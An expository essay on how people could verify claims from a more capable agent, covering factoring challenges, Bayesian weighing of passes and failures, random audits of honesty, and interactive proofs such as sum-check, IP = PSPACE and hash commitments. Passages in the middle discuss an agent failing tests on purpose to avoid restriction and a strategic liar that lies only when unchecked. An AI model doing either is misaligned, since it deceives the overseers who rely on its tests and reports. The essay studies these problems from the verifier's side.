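To avoid these faults, three institutions with no interest in helping one another could each multiply two random primes to produce a 2048-bit number. They would use code that outsiders have inspected and run it on offline machines, which they would then destroy. They would publish the three numbers on the same day and allow a month for answers. Only the factors would count as an answer, and anyone could check them.

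The same rules apply to other problems. The testers have to choose the question, because a prover who chooses it can work backwards from an answer. They should be able to explain why nobody already has the solution. It isn't enough that nobody could compute it, if someone could have picked the solution first and built the problem from it. They should set the problem's size well beyond the latest public record, and check the record again on the day of the test. They also need good reason to think that a solution exists and that an honest prover could send it in time. The answer should settle the whole claim, so the question should usually avoid words like "first" and "largest".

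Before publishing a challenge, the testers should run the check on a full-size example to confirm that it finishes. For factoring, they can make up a practice number whose factors they know. They should also pay a few good programmers to try to pass the challenge by any trick they like. A programmer who knew how Bitcoin makes its identifiers would have needed only a few minutes to pass the Alien Challenge.

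## What does passing or failing a challenge show?

Even a carefully built challenge can leak its answer, so testers have to judge how strong the evidence from a pass is. Suppose a letter-writer claims to speak for a being that can factor 2048-bit numbers, and the testers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that this is true. They set a challenge and estimate that an impostor has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting the factors through a leak. The letter-writer then sends the correct factors.

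After a pass, the probability that the being is real is only about 1%, even though an impostor would have failed 9,999 times out of 10,000. If a million people like this letter-writer took the test, we would expect one of them to be telling the truth and about 100 of the others to pass because of a leak, so only about one pass in 101 would be genuine.

*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

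odds after the test = odds before the test × P(pass | power) / P(pass | no power)

The top of the fraction is the probability that an agent with the power passes, which we take to be 1 for now. The bottom is the probability that an impostor passes, 0.0001. The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is therefore 10,000, and it turns odds of one to a million into odds of one to a hundred.

More challenges help a great deal if their leaks are independent. An impostor who needs three separate leaks has a one in 10¹² chance of passing all three challenges, so three passes turn the same starting odds into a million to one in the being's favour.

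| Probability before the test | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 1% | 99% |

The top row might suit a respected laboratory's claim to have built a large quantum computer, and the bottom row might suit a claim that most people find absurd. Even the absurd claim becomes credible after three passes. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xu argues that extraordinary evidence "might be more common than you think", and three sound factorisations would be an example of such evidence.

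### Leaks and lucky guesses

An impostor could also pass by guessing one of the primes, but for a 2048-bit number the chance is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁵, which is too small to affect the result when added to 1 in 10,000. Using a number twice as long would make a lucky guess even less likely, but the probability after one pass would still be 1%, so the testers would do better to work on preventing leaks.

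Forensic laboratories face the same problem with DNA. A reported match can be wrong because two people happen to share a profile or because the laboratory made a mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, give the likelihood ratio as

1 / [g + e × (1 − g)]

where g is the chance of a coincidence and e is the chance that the laboratory reports a false match. They consider a suspect whom the police found by searching a database, with starting odds of 1 to 1,000 and a profile that one person in a billion shares. If the laboratory never makes mistakes, the odds that the sample came from him rise to a million to one. If it reports a false match once in 10,000 times, they rise only to 10 to 1. At one false match in 100, he probably isn't the source.

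Courts in many places would not admit a DNA match without an estimate of g, but according to Thompson and colleagues, none had rejected one for lack of an estimate of e. People impressed by a 617-digit number could easily make the same mistake of neglecting e.

Repeating a test doesn't remove every kind of error. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests cleared him, but someone who repeated the first test in the same way could have made the same mistake.

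Factoring challenges have the same weakness if, for example, all three testers download the same faulty program for choosing primes. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that an impostor can get every answer at once, three passes leave the being's probability at 50% instead of 99.9999%. A fourth and fifth number from the same program would not change that.

### Other ways to pass

Very impressive results can make cheating look more likely. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). In a reported telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance alone would give about 7,420, plus or minus 77. The scores favour telepathy over chance by a factor of about 10¹³⁶.

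Jaynes still didn't believe in her telepathy, because chance was not the only other explanation for her scores. He grouped the others under the name "deception", including honest errors in the records, a small mirror that nobody noticed, and experimenters who left out her bad days. Any of these could have produced the scores as easily as telepathy, and he thought each was more probable to begin with. He put the starting odds of extrasensory perception at about 1 in 10 billion. To persuade him, the experimenters would have had to bring the total probability of every kind of deception below that.

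Jaynes had good reason to take deception seriously. From 1979 to 1982, two teenage conjurors working with the magician James Randi passed as psychics at an American laboratory that studied the paranormal. Their results fell sharply once the laboratory tightened its procedures. But Jaynes warns that people who give a claim low starting odds are sometimes wrong. Educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine.

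Jaynes once had the same trouble as the telepathists. He and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first other researchers did not believe them. They gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, which eventually worked. A factoring challenge also lets the doubter choose the problem, but only the person who made the number knows how carefully she guarded its factors. If she puts the chance of a leak at one in a million, a pass raises her probability that the agent's claim is true to 50%. A stranger who reads about the challenge online and puts the chance of a leak at one in a hundred gets only to 0.01%.

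If there was no leak, the factors may have come from a new algorithm, a quantum computer or a hidden helper. Either of the first two would make the claim "I can factor this number" true, but would be an alternative explanation if the claim were "I am an extraterrestrial." Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that some group on Earth has a secret way to factor, and one in a thousand that such a group would use it to pose as this alien. The chance of both is one in a million, the same as the chance we gave the alien's claim before the test. More factoring challenges can't distinguish the group from an alien, because both would pass every time. A hard enough hash problem might, since quantum computers have a much smaller advantage on those, but the alien might fail it too.

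Testers who see only the answers can't easily rule out a hidden helper. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can hold her own against two grandmasters by post if she plays White against one and Black against the other at the same time, and relays their moves between them. Similarly, a correct factorisation shows what the prover can do with the help of everyone it can reach. Testers can isolate a machine in a sealed room, but they can't isolate an alien who is supposedly communicating through a letter-writer.

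A prover can also seem powerful because it knows a secret it built into the challenge. *Measuring ASI*, a blog essay, proposes to recognise a superintelligence by having it write an exam that no human can pass but whose answers people can verify. An ordinary program can write such an exam by multiplying two large primes, keeping them as the answer key, and setting the product as the number to factor. In February 2026 the essay's author added a rule that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the key.

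Diehl answers the rival explanations by combining different kinds of problem. He admits that if an ancient scripture contained one mathematical signature, he would first consider time travellers, aliens or people running a simulation. He argues that several signatures from different branches of mathematics would make a superhuman author the simplest explanation. They would certainly make a Bronze Age author less plausible, but a time traveller who could copy one answer from a future textbook could copy three, so extra signatures do little to distinguish him from a god. Diehl replies that someone running our universe as a simulation would be a god under another name. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out the time traveller, who wouldn't need to be superhuman.

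### Power and honesty

Once the testers have ruled out every trick, they know that the being can factor large numbers. That doesn't show that it can cure diseases or run an economy, since programs that factor large numbers can do neither. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert in a domain as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about it, more than most people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it. Among people, ability in one area often goes with ability in others, but an alien or a machine may have developed differently. The testers can set challenges in more domains, but only where they can check the answers.

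A pass also gives no evidence of honesty. An honest being with the power to factor would send the right factors, and so would a dishonest one that wanted people to believe it, because multiplication would expose any wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a pass doesn't change the odds that the being is honest. Factoring is a good test of power because the answer is easy to check, but this also means that a prover who wants to pass has no opportunity to lie.

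Experts with similar abilities can reach different conclusions when their interests differ. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the papers sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to test. Testing the researchers' skill at statistics probably wouldn't show whether their interests had influenced their conclusions.

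### What a failure shows

Failing a challenge usually shows much less than passing it, because a powerful agent may fail for many reasons. It may be good at biology and bad at number theory, or it may have no interest in the test, like Alexander's cactus person. It may also fail on purpose, for instance because it expects people to restrict agents that seem too capable.

Suppose that, for such reasons, an agent with the power would pass only half the time. A pass still multiplies the odds that it has the power by 5,000, but a failure only halves them. After a failure, someone who began at 50% would be at 33%. Further failures may add little, because an agent that didn't want to answer one challenge probably won't want to answer the next.

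A failure is stronger evidence when the agent has claimed that exact skill and has a strong incentive to demonstrate it. If a company looking for investors truthfully says it can break 2048-bit keys, it should pass a fair test at least 95% of the time. Someone who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 5% if the company fails such a test or keeps finding reasons not to take one. A failure by an agent that never claimed the skill doesn't support a similar conclusion, so a failed challenge is poor evidence that an agent is too weak to be dangerous.

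### From checked claims to unchecked ones

People often want to rely on more claims than they have time to check. One way to do this is to audit a random sample, as tax offices do. If a tester checks each claim with probability 5%, each false one has a 95% chance of escaping. The chance of catching at least one of 20 false claims is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The chance of catching at least one false claim is 5% if the agent makes one and 95% if it makes 59. An audit can also deter lying. If an agent gains G from a successful lie and loses L from a discovered one, it gains on average by lying whenever 0.95 × G is more than 0.05 × L, so the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain to deter it. Losing everyone's trust might be a large enough penalty for an agent that expects to need people for a long time, but an agent planning one big lie may not care.

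This extends trust to claims that nobody has checked, and it works even if each check takes a lot of work. A tester who would need a year in a laboratory to check one claim can still pick 5% of the claims at random and check only those. But she must be able to check any claim she picks, and the agent must not be able to predict which ones she will pick.

Claims that nobody can check break both conditions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, and 200 of them are open-ended claims about what is good for people. If all 20 of its false claims are among those 200, the tester will catch none of them, even if she checks all of the other 800. She can't include the 200 in her sample, and the agent knows this as soon as it reads the question. The formula should count only the false claims she could have checked, so the number here is zero instead of 20.

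Asking a second powerful agent to confirm the claim may not help either. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Two agents that learned from the same source, or that both gain if people believe the claim, might agree whether or not it is true.

### Does a long record help?

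The best reply is that honesty may be a stable trait. Most of us think it's reasonable to trust a friend about things we can't check because she has told the truth about things we could. Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence a novice has about an expert. If an expert predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, a novice can't confirm it today, but anyone there on the day can. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something the novice doesn't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when each question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine and the patient recovers.

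Suppose the testers give an agent a 50% chance of being honest, a 40% chance of being a casual liar who lies in 1% of its claims, and a 10% chance of being a strategic liar who lies only when nobody can check. They then check 500 claims, and all are true. A casual liar would pass all 500 checks less than 1% of the time, so the testers can almost rule that out. The probability that the agent is honest rises from 50% to 83%. It would still be 83% after they checked another 10,000 claims and found them all true, because a strategic liar would also pass every check.

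So the reply is partly right. A long record can rule out carelessness and habitual lying, and with most people those may be most of what we worry about. To rule out strategic lying, the testers need evidence about how the agent behaves when it thinks nobody can check. They could look for old claims that seemed uncheckable when the agent made them but that a later discovery has settled, especially ones where a lie would have benefited the agent. If a strategic liar would lie in one in ten such cases, 30 true answers would raise the probability of honesty from 83% to about 99%. This works only if the agent believed that no check was coming, which may be hard for the testers to confirm when the agent is cleverer than they are. They would also need some reason to think that it won't start lying when the stakes are higher.

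Even then, honest agents can be mistaken. Goldman's novice learns that the astronomer is good at predicting eclipses because the eclipses eventually happen. With an open-ended claim, it may never become clear to everyone who was right. If Alexander's cactus person had a perfect record of honesty, we could conclude that it sincerely believes in universal love, but not that it is right, because nobody has ever been able to check its answers on that subject.

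## How can questioning check a claim that has no short proof?

Some precise claims have a definite answer but no known short proof. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* explains the problem with a fable. King Arthur orders Merlin, a magician of unlimited intelligence whom nobody trusts, to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple like each other. Merlin sees at once that this is impossible. Checking all 150! possible sets of marriages would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, but he finds a short proof: 79 of the knights are interested in only 78 ladies between them. Arthur can check this, so he gives up the plan.

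Arthur then asks for a seating plan for the Round Table in which no knight sits next to someone he would fight. This is impossible too, but Merlin can't find a short proof of it, so Arthur sentences him to eternity in a cave. As with a very large sudoku, a solution would be easy to check, but nobody knows how to give a short proof in every case where no solution exists.

Counting claims and many claims about games have the same problem. A list of twelve solutions to a logical formula proves that the formula has at least twelve, but not that it has exactly twelve. A full winning strategy for White has to include a reply to everything Black might do, and if Black has ten options on each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ lines of play.

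In 1985 Babai and, independently, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed letting the verifier ask questions that depend on coin flips and accept a small, known chance of error. The coin flips are essential because, as *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026) explains, a prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier could then read it like an ordinary proof, so the claim would have a short proof.

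### Which graph is it?

The simplest example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is a short witness that they are isomorphic, but nobody has found a kind of short witness that works for every pair that isn't isomorphic. Trying every renaming is hopeless even for graphs with 50 points, which can be renamed in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways.

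Suppose Merlin, the prover, claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. Arthur, the verifier, can test him like this:

1. Arthur secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. He renames the points of that graph at random and sends Merlin the result.
3. Merlin says which graph Arthur started with, and Arthur rejects the claim if he is wrong.

For example, let A be a hexagon and B a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours. Arthur picks B by coin flip, renames its points and sends Merlin the lines 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5 and 5–2. Merlin sees two triangles and answers B.

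An honest Merlin always answers correctly. But if both graphs had been hexagons, the scrambled hexagon would have been equally likely to come from either, so Merlin could only have guessed, however clever he was. With a fresh coin flip and renaming each time, his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would have been 1 in 1,048,576.

Arthur doesn't need to be able to tell the graphs apart himself. In the same way, someone who can't taste any difference between two wines can find out whether there is one by pouring them where a friend can't see and asking the friend which is which.

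The test fails if Merlin can see the coin. But Babai describes a proof by Goldwasser and Sipser that any interactive proof can be converted into one in which the verifier flips all its coins in public. The graph test also helps a prover who wants to keep secrets, because an Arthur who follows the rules learns only that the graphs differ. Merlin's answers just repeat the results of Arthur's own coin flips. Gozon and Tian point out that a dishonest Arthur could send a third graph instead and learn something from the answer.

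### The sum-check protocol

Scrambling works for graphs because a scrambled graph hides where it came from. Checking how many solutions a formula has takes a different idea, introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992). Its simplest form, the *sum-check protocol*, lets a verifier check the total of a sum that has too many terms to add up.

Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, illustrates the protocol with the polynomial

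g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

There are eight ways to set the three variables to 0 or 1, and Merlin claims that the eight values of g add up to 12. Arthur could check this by adding them himself. But with 300 variables, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

They do all the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. In each round, Arthur sends a *challenge*, here a random number from 0 to 100. Suppose the challenges are 3, 5 and 7.

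1. Merlin leaves x₁ open, adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. Arthur puts in X = 0 and X = 1, gets 1 and 11, and checks that they add up to 12. He then sends the challenge 3. At X = 3 the polynomial is 223, which leaves 21.
2. Merlin now has to show that the sum with x₁ = 3 is 21. He leaves x₂ open, adds over x₃, and sends X + 111, which is the same as X + 10. Arthur checks that 10 + 11 = 21 and sends the challenge 5. The polynomial there is 116 before reduction, which leaves 15.
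3. Merlin sends g(3, 5, X) = 8X + 54. Arthur checks that 54 + 62 = 116, which again leaves 15. He picks 7, where the polynomial is 110, which leaves 9.
4. Arthur works out g(3, 5, 7) = 54 + 21 + 35 = 110 for himself. This also leaves 9, so he accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long, so eight terms become four, then two, then one. Arthur needs the formula for g only at the end, when he evaluates it once. Before that, he needs to know only the highest power of each variable, so that he can reject any polynomial whose degree is too high.

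### Catching a false total

Now suppose Merlin claims that the total is 13. He can't send the true first polynomial, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. He has to send a false one, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values are 1 and 12. When Arthur's challenge is 3, the false polynomial gives 24 instead of 21, so Merlin has a new false total to defend.

| Round | True polynomial | Merlin's polynomial | Challenge | True value | Merlin's value |
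|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | X + 10 | 2X + 11 | 5 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 8X + 54 | 10X + 56 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Merlin's polynomials pass the check in every round because the checks only compare his answers with one another. Arthur then computes g(3, 5, 7), gets 9 instead of 25, and rejects the claim.

Merlin can escape only if a challenge falls where his false polynomial agrees with the true one, so a careful liar would choose one that agrees at several points. In the first round he could add 37(X − 2)(X − 3)(X − 4) to the true polynomial. This also raises the total from 12 to 13, but the added part is zero at 2, 3 and 4. At Arthur's challenge of 3, the false polynomial would then have the true value, 21, and Merlin could answer honestly from then on and pass.

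He can't arrange many such places. The difference between two polynomials of degree 3 or less is another polynomial of degree 3 or less. Modulo a prime, such a polynomial can be zero at no more than three numbers, unless it is zero everywhere. Merlin therefore has at most 3 chances in 101 of a lucky challenge in the first round. In the other two rounds the degree is 1, so he has at most 1 in 101 each time. His total chance is no more than

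3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101

or about 5%. The best possible liar gets 4.88%, because adding the three chances counts some outcomes twice. For m variables that each appear to at most the power d, MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) gives the general bound as md divided by the size of the modulus. That would be 9/101 here, because it treats all three variables as if they were cubed.

Arthur can reduce the error by using a larger prime. With the 39-digit prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, Merlin's chance of passing off a false total is about 3 in 10³⁸, and Arthur needs only 127 coin flips to pick each challenge. Even with 300 variables, each raised to at most the third power, Merlin's chance is at most about 5 in 10³⁶. The prime must also be larger than any total Merlin might plausibly claim, because otherwise two different totals could be equal modulo the prime, as 12 and 113 are modulo 101.

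Arthur must not reveal each round's challenge until he has received Merlin's polynomial for that round, because Merlin could cheat every time if he knew the challenge in advance. They therefore can't complete the protocol in one exchange, and a claim with 300 variables takes 300 rounds. Lund and colleagues say their protocol seems to be the first interactive proof in which the number of rounds has to grow with the size of the problem.

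### No hardness assumption

The limit on Merlin's chances comes from a theorem about how often a polynomial can be zero. The protocol's soundness is therefore statistical, meaning that the limit holds however much computing he can do. Even if he could factor any number or reverse any hash, he would still have at most 5 chances in 101.

Leaked answers can ruin a factoring challenge, but they do no harm here. Arthur only wants to know whether the total is 12, so it doesn't matter whether Merlin calculated his answers or got them from someone else.

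Arthur must trust his own arithmetic and his own coins. Most computer programs produce "random" numbers by stretching a short secret seed into a long string, and a powerful enough Merlin might work out the seed from the early challenges and predict the later ones. A verifier who uses such a program unknowingly relies again on a hardness assumption, namely that predicting the challenges is too hard for Merlin. Flipping real coins avoids this, but the chance of a mistake somewhere in the procedure is still far greater than 3 in 10³⁸.

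### Turning logic into arithmetic

Few people care about the total of 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. The protocol is useful because many other claims can be rewritten as sums like this one, by a method called *arithmetisation*. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and translate the logical words as follows:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x and y" becomes xy
- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy

For example, "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" becomes (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃). The polynomial is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding it up over all eight settings of the variables gives the number of solutions, which is three. Merlin runs the sum-check protocol on the polynomial to convince Arthur that the sum is three.

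In the last step Arthur might have to evaluate the polynomial at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and x₃ = 7, where it equals (−7) × (−6) = 42. These inputs have no logical meaning, since a statement can only be true or false, but using them is what makes the method powerful. Consider the formula "x₁ and x₂ and x₃", which is true for only one of its eight settings. Someone who checked a random setting would probably miss that one and conclude that the formula is never true. The corresponding polynomial, x₁x₂x₃, is non-zero at 97% of all points modulo 101, so checking a random point almost always shows that the formula is true for some setting.

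The gain is much larger with 300 variables. If such a formula has just one solution, nobody would find it by trying random settings, but the formula's polynomial, modulo 2¹²⁷ − 1, would be non-zero at nearly every point. Arithmetisation takes a difference that could be limited to one row of an enormous table and spreads it to almost every point.

A formula has no solutions exactly when the total is 0, so Merlin can now prove that something is impossible. The seating problem can be written as a formula that is true only when a plan keeps the peace, and true for every plan that does. If Arthur picks each challenge from N numbers, Babai shows that a lie about a formula of length n with k variables succeeds with probability at most nk/N. With the 39-digit prime as N, Merlin's chance of getting away with a lie about a formula with 1,000 symbols and 300 variables is at most about 2 in 10³³.

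Lund and colleagues originally wrote their protocol for the *permanent*, a number that is easy to define from a square grid of 0s and 1s but extremely hard to compute for large grids. If each row is a knight, each column is a lady and a 1 means that they like each other, the permanent is the number of ways to marry everyone to someone they like. In Babai's fable, Merlin learns of the protocol and tells Arthur to prepare for it by revising his algebra and getting dice. He offers to prove that the permanent of a certain grid with more than 100 million rows is zero, which would show that the seating plan is impossible.

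### From counting to games

Until late 1989, according to Lund and colleagues, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could establish little more than ordinary short proofs could. Babai describes how this changed within a month. On 27 November, Noam Nisan e-mailed some friends that he had an interactive proof for the permanent, but it needed more than one prover. On 13 December, he and three colleagues announced a version that needed only one. A dozen or more people then probably raced to find out how far the method could go. Adi Shamir announced the answer on 26 December in an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE".

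IP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with an efficient verifier. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory below some fixed power of the question's length. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proved that these classes are the same.

PSPACE includes many questions about who wins a game. In Hex, for example, two players take turns to put stones on a board and never move them, so a game on an 11-by-11 board ends within 121 turns. A computer can determine who wins from a given position by trying every line of play, one after another. This could take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer needs to store only the line it is working on. The same is true on larger boards. Chess-like games can fall outside PSPACE if they can go on for too long.

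The claim that White can force a win means that there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is another White move, and so on until White has won. Merlin and Arthur therefore need arithmetic for "there is" and "for every". If a polynomial has the value a when x is 0 and b when x is 1, they can use these rules:

- "for every x" becomes ab
- "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

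In a very small example game, Black picks x and then White picks y, each either 0 or 1, and White wins if x and y are different. That condition becomes x + y − 2xy. Setting y to 0 gives x, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − x, so "there is a y" turns the condition into 1 − (1 − x)x, or 1 − x + x². This is 1 whether x is 0 or 1, so "for every x" gives 1 × 1 = 1, and White wins. If White has to pick first, the same rules give 0, because Black can copy her.

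The x² in that calculation shows how the powers can grow. Each "for every" or "there is" can double the highest power in the polynomial, so after 121 of them it could exceed 10³⁶, and Merlin could not write the polynomial down. Shamir solved this by rewriting the formula so that no variable has to pass through more than a few of these steps. Another mathematician, Shen, soon found a different solution. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, Merlin can replace x² with x wherever only the values at 0 and 1 matter, which turns 1 − x + x² into 1. Arthur checks each replacement with another random challenge.

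In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe the result as replacing a perfect opponent with a random one. In an ordinary game of Hex, beating a random player proves very little, because a mediocre player could do it from a losing position. After arithmetisation, random challenges are enough to expose a false claim that White can always win.

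Arthur finishes the protocol knowing that White can win but not how. He could still play the game with Merlin's help by asking each turn for a move and a proof that White is still winning after it.

Arthur can't check claims outside PSPACE by questioning a single prover. A computer with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time could go through every possible conversation, calculate the best chance any Merlin has of being accepted, and use that to work out whether the claim is true.

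### Several provers

Arthur can check more if he has two provers who cannot communicate, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. In the protocol described by Babai and colleagues, he puts nearly all his questions to one prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the other. He rejects if the answers differ, and repeats the whole process many times. The second prover doesn't know what else Arthur has asked, so the provers have to agree beforehand on one enormous table of answers and stick to it. Two such provers can establish any claim with a witness of up to exponential length, a class called NEXP, although Arthur reads only a tiny part of the table. Some of these claims provably have no fast solution without coin flips, which nobody has proved about claims in PSPACE. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved a much stronger theorem, known as MIP* = RE. If the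 provers share entangled quantum particles, whose measurements can be correlated in ways that ordinary objects can't match, they can convince Arthur that a program will eventually stop, however long it would run. All these results depend on keeping the provers apart, which may be possible with two computers but would be hard with two letter-writers who both claim to speak for the same alien.

### What the prover needs

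IP = PSPACE covers a very broad class of problems, which Gozon and Tian describe, very informally, as essentially any problem we could dream of solving. But people still couldn't use it to check everything a superior intelligence told them, because Merlin's claim has to come as a formula or a computation, and Arthur has to be able to evaluate its polynomial himself at a point like (3, 5, 7). A person who can judge whether a clause in a contract is fair has no way to evaluate that judgement at x₁ = 3. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical protocols fail for this kind of reason when a computation relies on an oracle, such as human judgement.

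Merlin may also need far more computing power than it took to find the answer. According to MIT, Shamir's prover takes at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S bits of memory. For 100 bits, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, while the computation itself would either finish within about 10³⁰ steps or loop forever. Completeness guarantees that some honest prover could convince Arthur, but we may never be able to build one.

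An agent can know that something is true and still be unable to prove it with the sum-check protocol. Suppose an AI system discovers through a clever insight that a formula has no solutions. To run the protocol, it would have to calculate sums over astronomically many settings at whatever points Arthur chose, and its insight might not help with that. Babai lists it as an open question whether a prover that can't count solutions could ever prove such claims in general. If the AI can't complete the protocol, Arthur learns very little about whether the formula has a solution.

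An agent that claims to be good at counting should be able to pass questioning about its answers, because the protocol by Lund and colleagues only requires Merlin to compute permanents. The owner of a machine that supposedly computes permanents can therefore check an answer by questioning the machine itself. The machine will pass if it computes all permanents correctly, but it will almost certainly fail if its original answer was wrong, even if the owner could never have computed the right one.

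Many practical claims are also much easier to prove than a win at Hex. Someone who pays a company to run a large computation usually wants to know only that the company ran it correctly. MIT describes a protocol for this by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, built entirely from sum-checks, in which the prover's work stays within a fixed power of the size of the original computation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of steps that must happen in sequence. If a trillion operations can run in 1,000 layers, with each layer's operations running at once, the verifier's work depends far more on the number of layers than on the number of operations. The protocol saves the verifier little work when every step has to wait for the one before, and it also requires the computation to have a regular layout that the verifier can describe briefly.

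Sum-check also underlies the SNARKs with the fastest known provers, according to Thaler's *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*. SNARKs are very short proofs that a verifier can check without asking any questions, but their soundness is only computational.

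## What do hardness assumptions add if the agent might break them?

SNARKs can be so short because the verifier assumes that the prover cannot solve certain problems. An agent that can solve them can prove false statements. A factoring challenge also uses a problem that people believe is hard, but the agent passes by solving it.

If a verifier relies on a problem being too hard for an agent, it shouldn't also use that problem to test the agent's power. Suppose a verifier has been accepting proofs that are sound only if the prover can't factor large numbers. If the prover then factors a 2048-bit number to show how powerful it is, the verifier has to doubt all of those proofs.

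### Committing to an answer

Arthur could check more claims with two provers than with one, because provers who can't communicate have to fix their answers in advance. A *commitment* makes a single prover do the same. It works like a locked box that the prover gives to Arthur with an answer inside, while keeping the key. The commitment is *hiding* if Arthur can't see the answer, and *binding* if the prover can't change it.

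Gozon and Tian describe a protocol that uses such boxes. The prover claims that it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It locks each point's colour in a separate box, the verifier picks a line at random, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have matching ends, so in a graph with 100 lines the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching the prover. They repeat this with fresh boxes, and the prover swaps the three colours around at random each time so that the verifier never learns the colouring. After 10,000 rounds, the chance that a cheating prover has escaped detection is at most about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

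A prover that could change what is in the boxes would never fail, because it could wait for the verifier to pick a line and then show two different colours.

A hash function can provide the boxes. The prover commits to "red" by hashing the word together with a long random string and sending the hash. It opens the box by revealing the word and the string. Without the random string, the verifier could hash all three colours and see which one matches. Someone recovered the title of Kobeissi's paper from its hash in much the same way.

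To change red to blue afterwards, the prover would need a *collision*, a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Collisions for SHA-256 must exist, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes and far more inputs, but nobody has published one. The obvious method is to hash about 2¹²⁸ inputs and look for two with the same hash. That is far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ attempts needed for a preimage, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

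The prover could commit to a long proof by hashing all of it, but then it would have to reveal the whole proof for the verifier to check any part against the commitment. A *hash tree* lets it reveal one piece at a time. Suppose the proof has eight pieces. The prover hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the *root*, which serves as the commitment. To reveal piece 3, it sends that piece along with the hash of piece 4, the combined hash of pieces 1 and 2, and the combined hash of pieces 5 to 8. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one the prover committed to. For a proof with a billion pieces, the prover has to send 30 hashes with each piece, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

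If the prover could reveal two different versions of piece 3 that both lead to the same root, two different inputs must have produced the same hash somewhere on the way up. A prover who can change an answer has therefore found a collision.

### From Kilian's conversation to Micali's document

A verifier usually learns little from reading a few pieces of an ordinary proof, because a thousand-page proof with one wrong line looks fine on nearly every page. The prover therefore has to rewrite it as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, a longer version in which any error affects a large part of the text. The rewriting uses arithmetisation, which spread one row of a table over almost every point. In 1992 theorists proved that the witness for any claim in NP can take this form. The verifier can then catch a false claim about half the time by reading only a few randomly chosen bits, so a false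 claim survives 40 such checks about once in a trillion attempts.

Joe Kilian combined this kind of proof with hash trees in 1992. Chen and colleagues trace the long line of work on very short proofs back to him and to Silvio Micali. Kilian's protocol goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends it to the prover, who therefore can't have prepared a collision.
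2. The prover rewrites its proof in checkable form, builds a hash tree over it, and sends only the root.
3. The verifier flips coins to choose which positions to look at.
4. The prover reveals those pieces, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes the root for each piece and checks that the pieces fit together as a correct proof would.

If each check reads three pieces, 40 checks of a billion-piece proof require the prover to send about 120 kilobytes.

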